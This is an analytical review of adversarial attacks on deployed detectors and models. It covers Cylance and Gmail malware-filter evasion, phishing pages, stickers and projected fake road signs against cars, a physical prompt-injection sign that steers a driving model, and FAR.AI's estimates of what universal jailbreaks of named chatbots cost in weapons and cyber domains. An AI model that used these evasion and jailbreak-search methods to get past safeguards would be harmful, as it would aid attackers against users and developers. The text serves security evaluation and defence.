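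Adding things to a program is usually easier than removing them. An imaginary detector might give a file 6 points for code that records keystrokes, subtract half a point for each harmless-looking piece of text, and block any file that scores 3 or more. The attacker needs the keystroke code to steal passwords, so they can't delete it, even though that would be the quickest way past the detector. But adding seven pieces of harmless-looking text lowers the score to 2.5 without changing how the program works.

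In another way, malware writers have more freedom than people who alter images, because a person might notice a large change to an image but users rarely look at a program's bytes. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does harm. They count altered bytes anyway, as a rough measure of an attack's difficulty. But a detector that withstands every ten-byte change may still be easy to evade, because a real attacker can change more than ten bytes.

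A phishing page has to fool the detector and then a person. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) obtained hundreds of pages that had evaded a security company's detector, which compares a page's appearance with the sites of known brands. They showed some of these pages to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Most of the company's pages were crude, and participants easily recognised the crude ones they saw, but the best pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts. A count of pages that evade the detector therefore overstates the harm, and a developer with limited time should first fix the misses that also fool people. But the participants saw only screenshots, so the study can't show how many would have typed in a password.

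### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. According to the firm's summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, its researchers studied the product's engine and model to learn which features it extracted from a file. They found that it relied heavily on text strings and was strongly biased towards one video game. Adding selected strings to a malicious file changed its score enough for it to avoid detection.

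Antivirus software runs on the customer's computer, so an attacker who gets a copy can study it and has close to white-box access. The first person to find a flaw like the bias in Cylance's antivirus products does most of the work, because finding it takes expertise and others can then exploit it with very little. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice about the flaw, the CERT Coordination Center warned that unsophisticated attackers could apply the method to any program they had, without rewriting it.

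Reports of the bypass's success rate differ. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight as reporting success with all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger set of 384. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* puts the rate for the larger set at over 83%. The ten-out-of-ten result is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate as low as 74% (0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05), so it doesn't settle the matter. Cylance measured a rate of 50% in its own tests. Even at that rate, an attacker with five malicious programs would have a 97% chance of getting at least one through, if the programs succeed or fail independently.

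Cylance replied that this was not a universal bypass but a way past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". Three days after the announcement, it had a fix that added checks for tampering, made the model detect when certain features weighed too heavily, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining features in similar ways, and advised customers to keep other layers of detection. Cylance's objection is reasonable in principle, since a file that fools one component may still fail against the others, depending on how the components are connected.

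### Testing one part and testing the whole

Suppose a detector has three parts, an attack evades each part 30% of the time, and the parts fail independently. If every part can block a file, the attacker has to evade all three, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If any part can clear a file on its own, the attacker needs to evade only one, which happens 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. Testing a single part would give an evasion rate of 30% in both cases, which understates the first system's security and badly overstates the second's.

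In practice, the parts of a malware or phishing detector don't fail independently. A change that fools one part may also fool the next, or it may cause the next to detect the attack, so a tester can't calculate the security of the whole detector by multiplying the results for each part.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked Magika, a model that helps Gmail's malware filter identify file types, rather than the filter's malware scanners. The filter first scans an attachment for signs of known malware. It then uses the file type to choose a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs, because running every scanner on every file would be too slow. If an attack on Magika sends a malicious PDF to the scanner for Windows programs, the PDF scanner can't catch it, however good it is.

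Google had published Magika with its weights, and Gmail used the same version, so the researchers had full white-box access to the model. By changing 13 bytes of a file, they fooled Magika 90% of the time. That rate applies only to Magika, but in a proof of concept carried out with Gmail's permission, altered malware also got through the whole filter.

Magika identified file types more accurately than the older rule-based tools and let Google send 11% more files to specialised scanners. This improved the detection of ordinary malware, but Magika also gave skilled attackers a way around the scanners. Google has since deployed a hardened version, for which the researchers assume that the defender can keep a small set of secrets, like the key to a cipher. Against this version, a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time.

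### Four attackers against a three-level detector

Outsiders can rarely test a commercial system as thoroughly as Google let this team test Gmail. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built their own detector instead, based on what antivirus companies have disclosed about their products. It has three levels:

- Signatures are byte patterns from known malware. The detector has 236 of them, along with a list of files known to be harmless.
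- The static model classifies a file without running it. ("Static" describes the analysis here and has nothing to do with static attacks.)
- The dynamic model judges how a program behaves in an emulator, a simulated computer. Emulation takes about eight seconds per file.

In the standard version, the signatures and the static model can each block a file, and any file the static model classifies as harmless goes on to the dynamic model.

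Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious programs, 100 from each of seven families, by adding content that does not run. The attacker could make up to 500 queries per attack to a practice target, but none to the full detector. A program counted as evading the detector if any of the attacker's methods got it through, so the results are shares of goals. The four threat models differ only in what the attacker knows:

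| Threat model | Parts the attacker knows | Practice target | Attacks the signatures stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A public substitute model | About 75% |
| 2 | Signatures | The signatures and the substitute | About 25% |
| 3 | Static model | The real static model | About 75% |
| 4 | Both | The signatures and the real static model | About 25% |

The last column, for the standard version, shows that at most about 25% of the programs evaded the whole detector under threat models 1 and 3, and at most about 75% under 2 and 4. The true rates are lower if the later levels caught programs that the signatures missed. Across the detectors tested, the share of attacks that worked on both the practice target and the full system grew as the attacker knew more.

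The signatures caught as many files from an attacker who had stolen the static model, but didn't know about the signatures, as from an attacker who knew nothing. One reason is that the harmless content an attacker adds can match a signature, so a change that fools the static model may make the file easier to catch. A test of the static model alone would count such a file as a success for the attacker and understate the security of the whole system. But this protection depends on keeping the signatures secret, and antivirus products often store them on the customer's computer.

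The study also has an example of the opposite error, where a high detection rate on ordinary malware would not reveal a detector's weakness to attack. To save time, some versions let the static model clear a file alone when it is confident enough. One of the fastest caught about 96% of ordinary malware, with false alarms on about 1% of harmless files, and took about a tenth as long per file as the standard version. But an attacker who fooled its static model had often beaten the entire detector. Its dynamic model was trained on only 3,373 emulation reports, compared with 67,611 in the standard version, and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

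Ponte and colleagues expect a real attacker to do at least as well as theirs, which didn't target the dynamic model or adjust to the full system's responses. They also didn't test packing, a common way of compressing or encrypting a program to hide its contents. The results probably overstate how well the signatures work, too. The malware is from early 2022 and the signatures are from April 2025, so the people who wrote them may have had three years to study these programs. Signatures would presumably catch a smaller share of new malware.

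Two leading designs for multi-part phishing detectors also proved significantly less robust than their original papers had reported when Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) attacked them in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*.

### What real attackers have done

Criminals may not use any of these methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for phishing pages that its deep-learning detector had been unsure about, and there were about 9,000 from July 2022 alone. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined some of the others and found tricks that attackers have used for decades. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical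 review of research on evasion, lists blurring, cropping and misspelling among them.

The company's analysts looked at pages that the detector had classified as uncertain, so this evidence leaves out any page confidently classified as harmless, which is what a successful gradient attack would produce. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues partly address this gap in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, which studies messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. But recipients had recognised and reported these messages, so the collection leaves out any that fooled the recipients too. Both samples probably miss the most skilled attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

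There is evidence that researchers measure the wrong costs when they study attacks. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution. The third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an attack algorithm. A criminal paying for people's time might well prefer the method with 608 queries. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

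Real systems can also deny attackers the feedback they need. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first few are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The detector responds with a delay, so a spammer whose message disappears may not know which layer caught it, or even that a model was involved.

### How much access companies give

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about the access their systems give outsiders. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% reported access that would allow a black-box attack. A quarter reported that outsiders had no access to the model, its data or its outputs, and 7.4% reported that outsiders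 could submit inputs but not see any output.

The survey also compared respondents' query limits with the number of queries used in published attacks. Of 11 papers on black-box attacks, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, while only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries. This comparison overstates the gap, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more. In total, about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, including about 16% who set no limit. Those 16% deserve the most attention, because the real attacks reviewed in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* typically began when someone found a way to make unlimited queries.

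Only about one respondent in seven worked in cybersecurity, so the averages may not fit malware detectors. Companies also reported the access they believe they give. An antivirus company could truthfully reply that it lets no outsider see its model, even though every customer's computer has a copy.

### Whether the past is a guide

The main objection to relying on this record is that observed attacks show only what attackers have needed so far. If a misspelled brand name gets a page past the detector, attackers have no reason to compute a gradient. Once developers stop the easy tricks, the next easiest method becomes worth using, and for Gmail that could have been a gradient attack. Disguising a malicious program from a specialised scanner is usually laborious, whereas fooling Magika took a known algorithm and a published model. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues present the Magika attack as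 a real case in which an attacker should prefer adversarial examples to simpler changes.

Skilled attacks can also become cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious mark in common, not the optimisation. This is largely programming, so AI coding tools should reduce its cost, but none of these studies measured by how much. The phishing pages date from 2022 and the survey from 2023, before AI agents could handle long programming tasks. Ponte and colleagues generated their attacks with a conventional search algorithm from an open-source library, so part of the engineering was already available for free.

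Recorded attacks are more useful for deciding which tests to run first than for deciding when to stop testing. If a detector fails against misspellings and blurred logos, testers don't need a gradient attack to show that it is weak. If it passes, and attackers can buy the product or download one of its models, the lack of recorded gradient attacks is a poor reason to leave them out of the test.

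## Road-sign recognition in cars

To mislead a car's sign recognition, an attacker has to change something on the street. The car's camera then photographs it from many distances and angles, in varying light, and the car combines those images before it acts. An attack that works on a single digital image can fail at any of these stages. In some tests on commercial cars, however, the car's own processing made a weak attack succeed.

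### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known experiments on road signs, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Faint changes like those used on digital images might not have worked, because a camera may not pick them up. The team instead used plainly visible stickers designed to resemble graffiti, which most people ignore.

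They searched for a single design that would work across many photographs of the sign:

minimise the average over i of L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), y*), plus penalties.

Here xᵢ is a photograph taken from one distance and angle, M limits the change δ to the stickers, Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the photograph, and y* is the label the attacker wants. The attacker lowers the loss this time because it measures how far the model's answer is from y*. The penalties keep the change small and rule out colours that a printer can't reproduce.

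In the laboratory, the classifier read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 camera positions, 5 to 40 feet away. A second design, made to look like scrawled words, worked from 10 of the 15. The researchers then drove towards the first design at up to 20 mph while filming with a phone, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A similar attack on another classifier, trained mostly on German signs, succeeded from 80% of positions and in 87.5% of frames.

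These rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers and used their weights to design the attacks. They also cropped each image by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. With looser, partly random crops, the average rate of misreading the sign as the intended label fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other, though both still misread the sign at least 90% of the time. Some laboratory successes were also narrow. From one position, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%. The experiments showed that printed stickers can fool a classifier across different distances and angles, but they did not involve a car acting on the classifier's output.

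### From laboratory classifiers to cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, carried out without access to the model. In 2020, technicians at the security firm McAfee tricked a Tesla with a two-inch piece of black tape. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* describes how they stuck it across the first digit of a 35 mph sign. The car read the limit as 85 mph, and its cruise control accelerated. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), a passing driver would almost never notice the tape. The cars were 2016 models with cameras from the supplier Mobileye, which Tesla stopped using that year, so the result was already out of date for new Teslas when it appeared.

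Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, ran a much broader test, which the university called the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer car brands (UC Irvine, 2025). The team tried three representative attack designs from earlier research, all using stickers with swirling, multicoloured patterns. Some aimed to hide a real sign, and others to make the car detect a sign that wasn't there. The materials were cheap: free software, a computer with a graphics card, and a colour printer.

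Some attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain cars, but they didn't carry over well to other cars, and overall success rates were much lower than the team had expected from earlier papers. The university's announcement emphasised how cheap and easy the attacks were. The stickers were cheap and easy to make, but an attacker who printed a published design would often have failed.

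One likely reason is that the published designs fit the model they were made on too closely. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated an older fake-stop-sign attack against eight models. The attack fooled the model it was designed on 98.6% of the time, but fooled none of the others more than 20.4% of the time.

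### A car that remembers signs

Wang's team found another likely reason, which is that many commercial systems use what the team calls *spatial memorization*. Once the car has recognised a sign at some place, it keeps the sign in memory even if later images don't show it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore fool the car throughout its approach, while an attacker who wants to fake one only has to fool it once. Wang said that this made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

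The share of frames on which an attack works, the usual measure in earlier papers, misses this difference. Wang's team designed new measures that model the car's memory mathematically. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose a car looks at a sign n times and an attack fools each look with probability p, independently of the others. If the car remembers every sign it recognises, an attack that hides a sign succeeds with probability pⁿ, and one that fakes a sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Eykholt and colleagues had expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames instead. With 11 looks, the two designs give opposite results:

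| How the car combines 11 looks | Hiding a sign, 84.8% success per look | Faking a sign, 10% success per look |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 99.7% | 0.03% |
| Memory | 16% | 69% |

The 84.8% is the rate from the drive-by test, and the calculation here assumes that every misreading hid the stop sign. Readings from similar distances are not independent, so the exact percentages mean little. But a tester who reports only a rate per frame can't tell whether the car is safe, and may rank two attacks in the wrong order.

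Memory also complicates testing. If a car recognises a fake sign on its first pass, it may keep displaying the sign on the next nine, and the tester will record ten successes when there was only one. Wang's team recommended driving the car away from the site after each run and checking that its memory is clear.

Ma and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, followed this procedure when they tested fake signs on cars from two leading brands. They used an image generator to make patterns that resemble street art or advertising but cars recognize as signs. They drove each car past each pattern ten times while someone in the back seat watched the displays. The car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of runs. The team had no access to either car's model and designed the patterns using a public one.

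This is the strongest published result against commercial cars among these studies, although the drives took place on a single sunny afternoon and the result was a symbol on the dashboard, not an emergency stop. The team tested braking in a simulator, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs and three older designs never did. At least one of the older designs failed because the car recognised it only at about 15 metres, too late to affect its decision. A single wrong reading is thus enough to put an error in a car's memory, but it must come early enough to change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a similar result for missed objects, where attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could have no effect once tests included the car's tracking, planning and control.

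### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most of the effort put into subtly altering road signs makes little sense for an attacker. Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can cover the stop sign with a bag or knock it down. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and always stops the model from recognising the sign, from any angle and in any light, whereas a subtle alteration takes skill and may not work on a passing car.

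The argument also applies to defences. Stop signs blow over in the wind, and some junctions that need them have none, so a self-driving car must cope with a missing sign whether or not anyone attacks it. A car that copes safely also avoids most of the harm an attacker could do by hiding a sign. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a developer should want a classifier that resists tiny changes if it reads ordinary signs less well.

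They looked for a real product where an attacker would need a change that people can't distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. They accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. A threat model that requires subtlety should therefore specify what the attacker gains from it.

Putting stickers on a stop sign could plausibly work for longer than knocking it down, since a road crew will probably replace a missing sign sooner than it cleans off graffiti. Deniability is a less convincing advantage, because a fallen sign can pass for an accident, while a printed pattern that turns out to fool one car's software is evidence of a planned attack. Stickers can even be worse for the attacker when a person is supervising the car, because the driver can still read the sign, whereas knocking it down misleads both the driver and the software.

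Ma and colleagues give scale as a reason, since a fake sign can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, and the attacker doesn't have to damage real signs one by one. But a picture of a genuine sign could go in the same places, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that shops already sell shirts with speed limits on them. Ma and colleagues reply that their patterns don't break traffic rules and attract less suspicion. Their survey of 121 people supports this only in part. Just 21% took the pattern for a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an actual one, but only 41% thought the pattern likely to appear in daily life.

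Subtlety matters most to an attacker who wants a crash to look like the car's fault, perhaps to damage its manufacturer. Braking hard for no visible reason looks like a defect, whereas a missing sign would help to clear the car. Stickers would also leave evidence of the attack, but light may not. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes how researchers at Ben-Gurion University projected fake signs from a drone. Showing a sign for a tenth of a second was enough to fool a driver-assistance system, and many people would miss a sign shown so briefly. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used a near-infrared display that people can't see and that an attacker can switch on remotely. They report high success rates on 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres, though they tested models rather than complete commercial cars.

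Mobileye executives, speaking to Ars Technica, disputed that the drone had "spoofed" their system, because the company reserves that word for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as a sign. This objection is fair for a picture of a genuine sign on a van, which might fool a human driver too. It is weaker for a sign that vanishes before most drivers notice it, and it doesn't apply to infrared light, which people can't see.

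The threat model determines which test to run. If an attacker wants to cause any crash at a particular junction, the tester should remove the sign and see what the car does. If the attacker wants one manufacturer's cars to brake on a motorway for no apparent reason, the tester should try brief, remote and invisible fake signs, and measure braking as well as recognition.

### Measures outside the model

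One defence against these attacks is to make the sign classifier more robust. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a new training method against the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, using two printed bars on a real speed-limit sign. Models trained this way read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 of 16 for ordinary models. The 16 cases were four photographs, each shown to four models. The farthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres away, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. The attacks were static, and the paper leaves adaptive ones to future work.

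In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, made the case that most companies should look outside the model first. They compare the costs of an ordinary and a robust model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every error costs the same, and training costs are ignored, the robust model is worth having only when

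A × p > z.

If a model is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, a robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. Robust image classifiers lose far more than those 0.95 percentage points. If a sign classifier lost 7.6 points, the average Bunzel found on CIFAR-10, attackers would have to tamper with 8% of all the signs it reads before the robust version became worthwhile.

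Errors under attack may do more harm, since an attacker can choose the most dangerous junction. If c is the harm from such an error relative to an ordinary one, the condition becomes c × p × (A − z) > (1 − p) × z. With one sign in a million under attack, c would have to be about 87,000. Even this figure favors the robust model, because the formula assumes that the model misreads attacked signs no more often than ordinary ones.

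Raff and colleagues don't discuss road signs, but several of their measures apply to them. They suggest hand-written rules that limit when a system acts on a prediction. Such rules could stop a car from braking sharply for a 5 km/h limit on a motorway unless its map shows the same limit, or from speeding up by 50 mph because of one sign. The researchers also recommend retraining models regularly, which may stop attacks designed for the old version from working, and checking a random sample of predictions by hand to estimate p. Other sensors help too. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) points out that a self-driving car that misses an obscured stop sign will still detect cross traffic and brake.

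These measures have drawbacks. A rule that rejects surprising speed limits may reject a real one at roadworks, and sign memory, which protects against hidden signs, makes attacks with fake signs easier. Raff and colleagues also make an exception for products that a motivated attacker can take apart, such as Cylance's antivirus software, for which they consider robust models necessary. This exception seems to cover cars, since anyone can buy one. Manufacturers also cannot rely on keeping their models secret, because the attackers who achieved the 97% success rate on commercial cars had never seen the models inside them.

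A safeguard outside the model also has to work independently of it. Some experimental vehicles use a single model that both reads text and decides what to do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked such systems with signs containing written instructions, a physical form of prompt injection. They tested driving and drone agents and a small number of tasks on a real robotic vehicle, not commercial cars. The Drive describes one case in which a sign reading "Proceed" could direct a driving model through a crossing with pedestrians on it. The model could detect the pedestrians, so a second sensor would have helped only if it could trigger the brakes independently of the model.

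## The AI Security Leaderboard: estimating what a jailbreak costs

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon or a cyberattack needs an account and a wording of the request that gets past the safeguards. Each attempt to find that wording by trial and error costs a small fee, so a tester can estimate the cost of a jailbreak by running the same search and adding up the fees. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 for the flagship models of four developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

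### The attacker in the test

The attacker is a paying customer with black-box access through the developer's API (the interface that programs use to reach a model). All the attacks are static, though some include a prewritten follow-up message. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would cost too much, although they expect them to do better against the strongest models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, also says this is deliberately not the hardest possible test, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which accompanies an interview with him.

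The attacker's goals are 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests state a harmful purpose openly. The other half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The experts disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where the same information has more legitimate uses. To check that the requests were clearly harmful, FAR.AI also asked the four models to classify all 360, and only one of the 1,440 judgements labelled a request harmless.

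FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without any attack, to measure the effect of repetition alone. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Repetition therefore explains very little of the results that follow.

### Two pools and three stages

The attacks combined known techniques, most of them public. More than 100 million combinations are possible. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced *red-teamer*, a person who attacks systems to test them, chose another 500. The random pool represents an attacker who has a list of techniques but doesn't know which ones work. The expert pool represents someone who knows the field but hasn't tailored the attacks to a particular model.

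Trying all 1,500 combinations on every request and all four models would have taken more than two million attempts. FAR.AI instead tested each combination in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Try it on 8 requests, and keep it if it works on at least 4.
2. Try it on 24 different requests, and keep it if it works on at least 12.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and call it a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54, or 75%.

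The first stage rejects few good candidates. A combination that works on exactly 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing it. One that works on only 30% still has a 19% chance, so many weak candidates remain for the later stages to remove. The 75% threshold is higher than some attackers need, since a person who wants one answer could use a technique that works on a third of requests.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks for two models, none for the others

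The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random pool (1,000) | Expert pool (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Experience raised the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 (about 12 times as high) and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (about 26 times as high). Someone who picked one combination from the expert's list would have had about a three-in-four chance of getting a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

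The expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses. Attacks from both pools did best on the same models and domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer can therefore use a cheap random search to learn which domains are weak, though the search will badly underestimate how easily an experienced attacker could exploit them.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, probably partly because developers guard this domain more heavily. When FAR.AI sent the biological requests without an attack, all four developers' systems blocked most of them before the model began to reply. Google's system blocked at least 97% of them, but no more than 3% of the requests in any other domain. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's system blocked hardly any chemical requests this early, but GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted every chemical attack.

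Newer models were not always safer. The expert pool found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains it found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in either pool.

### What the grader missed

A language model graded the replies, checking whether each one complied, stayed on topic and contained the expected harmful content. Five FAR.AI staff then labelled 600 replies by hand. Judged against their final labels, the grader counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

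False alarms at that rate are very unlikely to produce a universal jailbreak, because a combination that never worked would be marked successful on fewer than two of the 72 requests on average. The misses matter more because, if the grader's errors are spread evenly, a combination has to work on about 98% of requests to average a measured success rate of 75%. The grader may therefore have rejected many combinations that worked on 80 or 90% of requests.

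In biology, the grader missed a third of real successes and gave no false alarms. If those misses were spread evenly, even a perfect combination would average 67% and usually fail the test. They can't be spread quite that evenly, since ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 passed. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

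Grading errors are less likely to explain the clean results for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The 600 replies included 200 from older Anthropic and OpenAI models, and the staff found no real jailbreaks in those 200, so the grader had none to miss. But the sample included no replies from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The staff who labelled the replies were not weapons specialists, and they judged the replies for detail and relevance, not correctness. Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that capable models lose little accuracy when jailbroken, but their own test doesn't measure accuracy.

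### From attempts to dollars

The simplest estimate divides what FAR.AI spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This gives $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it.

The second estimate imagines an attacker who takes candidates from the pool in random order, screens each on 8 requests, and spends more only on those that work on at least half. The attacker stops at the first one that passes a longer test. The expected cost is

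c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N × R.

- The price of one attempt, c, depends on the length of the text and the developer's API prices.
- The bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets 8, and the share s that passes the screen gets 95 more. With 103 attempts, the attacker can usually tell a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. Telling 80% from 75% would take 441.
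- N is the number of candidates that the attacker expects to try before one passes both tests. If 1% of the pool would pass, N is 100.
- R, the redundancy factor, is 1 if the successful combinations have nothing in common, and rises as they share more techniques.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 5% of candidates pass the screen, N is 100 and R is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate, or 1,275 for 100 candidates. These cost $63.75, and multiplying by R gives about $96. If the attacker skipped the screen and made 103 attempts for every candidate, the cost would be about $773.

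R is the hardest factor to justify. An attacker who draws candidates at random will, on average, find the first working jailbreak equally soon whether or not the working ones resemble each other. Timm and colleagues reason instead that ten near-copies of a jailbreak amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten scattered ones. The similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to fix all the near-copies at once.

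The formula also leaves out the cost of building the tools, the attacker's time and any accounts that the developer suspends. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price. At $0.05 per attempt, $96 pays for about 1,900 attempts to get dangerous information. A developer that monitors accounts might intervene long before the last one.

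### Costs by domain

The formula gives these costs for the two weaker models:

| Model and method | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, without | $719 | >$14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
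| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without | $3,300 | >$14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, every entry is ">$14,200".

With screening, Gemini 3.1 Pro costs about two to three times as much to break as Grok 4.5 in each domain where both broke. Timm and colleagues note that the ranking of the models is the same whichever method is used to estimate costs. The ranking of domains does change. For Grok 4.5, dividing spending by jailbreaks found makes cyber the cheapest of the four domains where it broke, at $24, while the formula makes it the most expensive, at $206. The formula penalises near-copies and combinations that only just reach 75%, so many of the cyber jailbreaks may be one or the other. A developer deciding which domain to fix first could get opposite answers from the two methods.

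### What "more than $14,200" means

If no candidate succeeds, the tester can't estimate N directly, so Timm and colleagues use the zero-success bound. When 1,000 random candidates all fail, universal jailbreaks make up at most about 0.3% of the pool, at 95% confidence. The attacker should then expect to try at least 333 candidates, and multiplying that number by the cost of testing each one gives a lower bound on the jailbreak's cost in dollars.

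The bound therefore depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. For the same model, it would have been about $142,000 if 10,000 candidates had failed and about $1,420 if only 100 had. The bound is also consistent with 300,000 working jailbreaks, which is 0.3% of 100 million combinations.

Timm and colleagues' results give 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists, finding it costs at least $14,200 on average. They write that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, which is too strong because some attackers will be lucky and spend less. If 0.3% of candidates work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a working one among the first 100, for about $4,300.

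The bound also covers only random search in this pool. It doesn't apply to an attacker who uses other techniques, learns from refusals or has an expert's sense of what works. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has already found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result because the jailbreak was found by other means.

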